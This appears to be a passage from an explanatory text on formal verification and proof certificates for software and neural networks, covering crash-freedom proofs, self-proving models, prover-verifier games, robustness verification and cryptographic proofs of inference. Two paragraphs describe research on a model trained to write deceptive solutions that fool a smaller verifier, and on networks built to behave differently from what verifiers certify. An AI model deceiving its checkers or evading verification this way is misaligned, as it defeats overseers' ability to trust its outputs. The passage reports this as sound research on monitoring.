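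According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an Anthropic project automatically turned existing crash tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the programs meet them. The proofs total about 180 million lines and are written for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

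EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that a test program calling the library will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The guarantee holds for a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The guarantee is strong, since no amount of testing could cover every input of that size. But each proof covers one test program, not every way an application could call the library. The proof also doesn't automatically apply to the same source code compiled for a laptop's Intel chip. And it doesn't show that the library's results are right. A refund library with misplaced brackets could have a valid proof of this kind and still return the wrong refund, £36.55, because a wrong refund isn't a crash. Anthropic's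 *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors, which break unwritten rules for how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

The project avoided much of the translation problem by choosing a property that means nearly the same thing for every program. Proving the stronger property that a program's results are correct requires a specification for each task. OpenNET reports one such proof, which shows that compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard. The shop could aim for a similar proof, but it would first have to write its refund terms as precisely as that standard.

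### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers can be checked against the question alone, with no further specification. Asked for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, a network might print "83, 97". Anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right, whether the network calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed. When a number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors can be extremely hard, but a computer can still multiply them in almost no time.

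An answer that a number can't be factored is harder to check. For example, 8,053 is prime, so a network asked for its factors should reply "none", but that leaves the user nothing to multiply. To make the reply checkable, the network would have to add a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simple program confirm the answer.

*SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "warrant" for a record of this kind, such as a logical derivation, that is separate from the verdict and that a second, independent tool could check. A map of which words a network attended to doesn't qualify, because it may help a researcher form a guess but doesn't establish that the verdict is right.

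**Self-proving models.** In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained small transformers to supply such certificates. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 15 it is 3, and the certificate is the pair 1 and −3, because

48 × 1 + 15 × (−3) = 3

A checker confirms that 3 divides both 48 and 15 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 3, so no larger common divisor exists.

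The checker rejects every wrong answer, whatever network produced it and however unusual the input. A calibrated probability can't guarantee this for a single answer, because it describes a group of answers. However, the network must learn to produce the certificate as well as the answer. In the experiment, a network trained on examples of accepted certificates was right almost 99% of the time but proved only about 60% of its answers. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples raised the share it proved to about 96%. A user could send the unproved answers to a slower method, as the shop sends doubtful refunds to a clerk.

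**Prover–verifier games.** Most questions have no such simple checker, so researchers have also tried training a model to check answers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller model judge them. They rewarded the large model in one role for writing correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in another for writing wrong solutions that the small model accepted. They then retrained the small model on both kinds of solution.

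Over several rounds, the small verifier model became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging solutions written in the honest role, but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. A model trained to write legible solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only to be correct. The method gives no guarantee, because the verifier is itself a neural network. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers.

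Neither approach would help much with a question like "Is this customer angry?", which has no certificate and often no agreed answer. Both also require the network to output more than its answer.

### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove something about a network without changing what it outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form. For a network f, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, the claim is

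for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

The oldest standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of requirements for a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and returns one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that it never returns "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

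A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x − 2) and max(0, 2 − x), and its output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 1 and 3. Each unit stays between 0 and 1 on that range, so adding their upper limits gives a bound of 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it allows for both units being 1 at once, which can't happen.

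The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 2. The first unit is 0 below 2 and the second is 0 above 2, so the output is at most 1 in each half. This proves the claim for all of the infinitely many values of x, which no list of tests could do.

Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. Practical verifiers stop after a time limit, so they may return a proof, a counterexample or no result.

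De Palma and colleagues work mainly with local robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. They use it to produce explanations with a guarantee. Their software looks for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, prevent any permitted change to the others from altering the answer. This check covers every altered input within the chosen limits, whereas deleting words one at a time tests only a few. They obtained useful results for an image classifier with about 230,000 on/off units, although some pixels remained undecided when the verifier ran out of time.

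That network recognises handwritten digits, and a language model with billions of weights is far larger. The claim to be checked is also difficult to write when the inputs are text. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. A shop can define every price from £1 to £500, but nobody has a formula for "every message in which a customer reports a fault". A robust network can also give wrong answers. For example, a network that approves every refund is perfectly robust because its answer never changes, but it will approve refunds that should be refused.

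#### Small networks with exact proofs

For some small networks, researchers can prove that every answer is right. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, studied 15 networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a description of the task, with no training examples. They proved 12 of them exact on every input in a stated range. Here are two of those and one that came close:

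| Task | Weights | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check digit of a card number | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | Exact |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Exact after one correction |
| Income tax at 2024 rates | 161 | Incomes up to $2 million | Within $1.90 |

The proof can cover all 10¹⁶ card numbers, too many to run one by one, because the network's internal sums can take only 145 different states, and a program can follow all of them. The correction to the second network shows that the translation step failed again. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day.

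Like the Transformer Programs described earlier, these networks are easy to analyse because of how they were made. Training doesn't usually produce such tidy weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also concede that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a stand-alone rule.

### When the deployed arithmetic differs

A proof about a network can be valid and still fail to describe the network in use. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. The order of operations then matters:

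(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders. In 2025, Szász and colleagues presented networks they had built to detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, meaning it could prove such a network safe even though the same weights could misbehave on the user's machine.

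These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary network is much less likely to behave so differently from one machine to another. But a customer who receives a network and a proof from a supplier they don't trust can't rule one out. Even without an attack, rounding could change an answer close to a decision boundary.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues deal with this by proving that every sum in most of their networks stays small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to be exact in any order. Their proofs therefore hold on any machine that follows the standard rules for that format, but not for the 16-bit formats that many companies use to save time and memory. One of the networks, which calculates distances in a maze, starts to give wrong answers in 16-bit arithmetic after 684 steps. A company that verifies a network and then compresses it has to verify the compressed version too.

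### Proving which network ran

Customers of a service such as Jev have a more basic problem, because they can't see which network produced an answer. The company could replace it with a cheaper one without telling them. Cryptography offers a remedy. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights w without revealing them. With each answer y to a request x, it then sends a proof that

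y = f(x; w)

where f is the published design of the network. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The drawback of such a proof is the time it takes to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang produced one for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, while Jev takes at most half a second to answer. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, so it was easy to send.

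A proof of the equation does not establish that y is correct. A network that ignores return fees would get a valid proof for £40.80 every time, because it did produce that answer. The proof is useful alongside other evidence, such as test results. If the shop has tested one version of a network on 600 labelled refunds and used the results to choose a threshold, those results apply only to that version. A cryptographic proof would show that the same version is still answering, but not that customers are still sending the same kinds of request.
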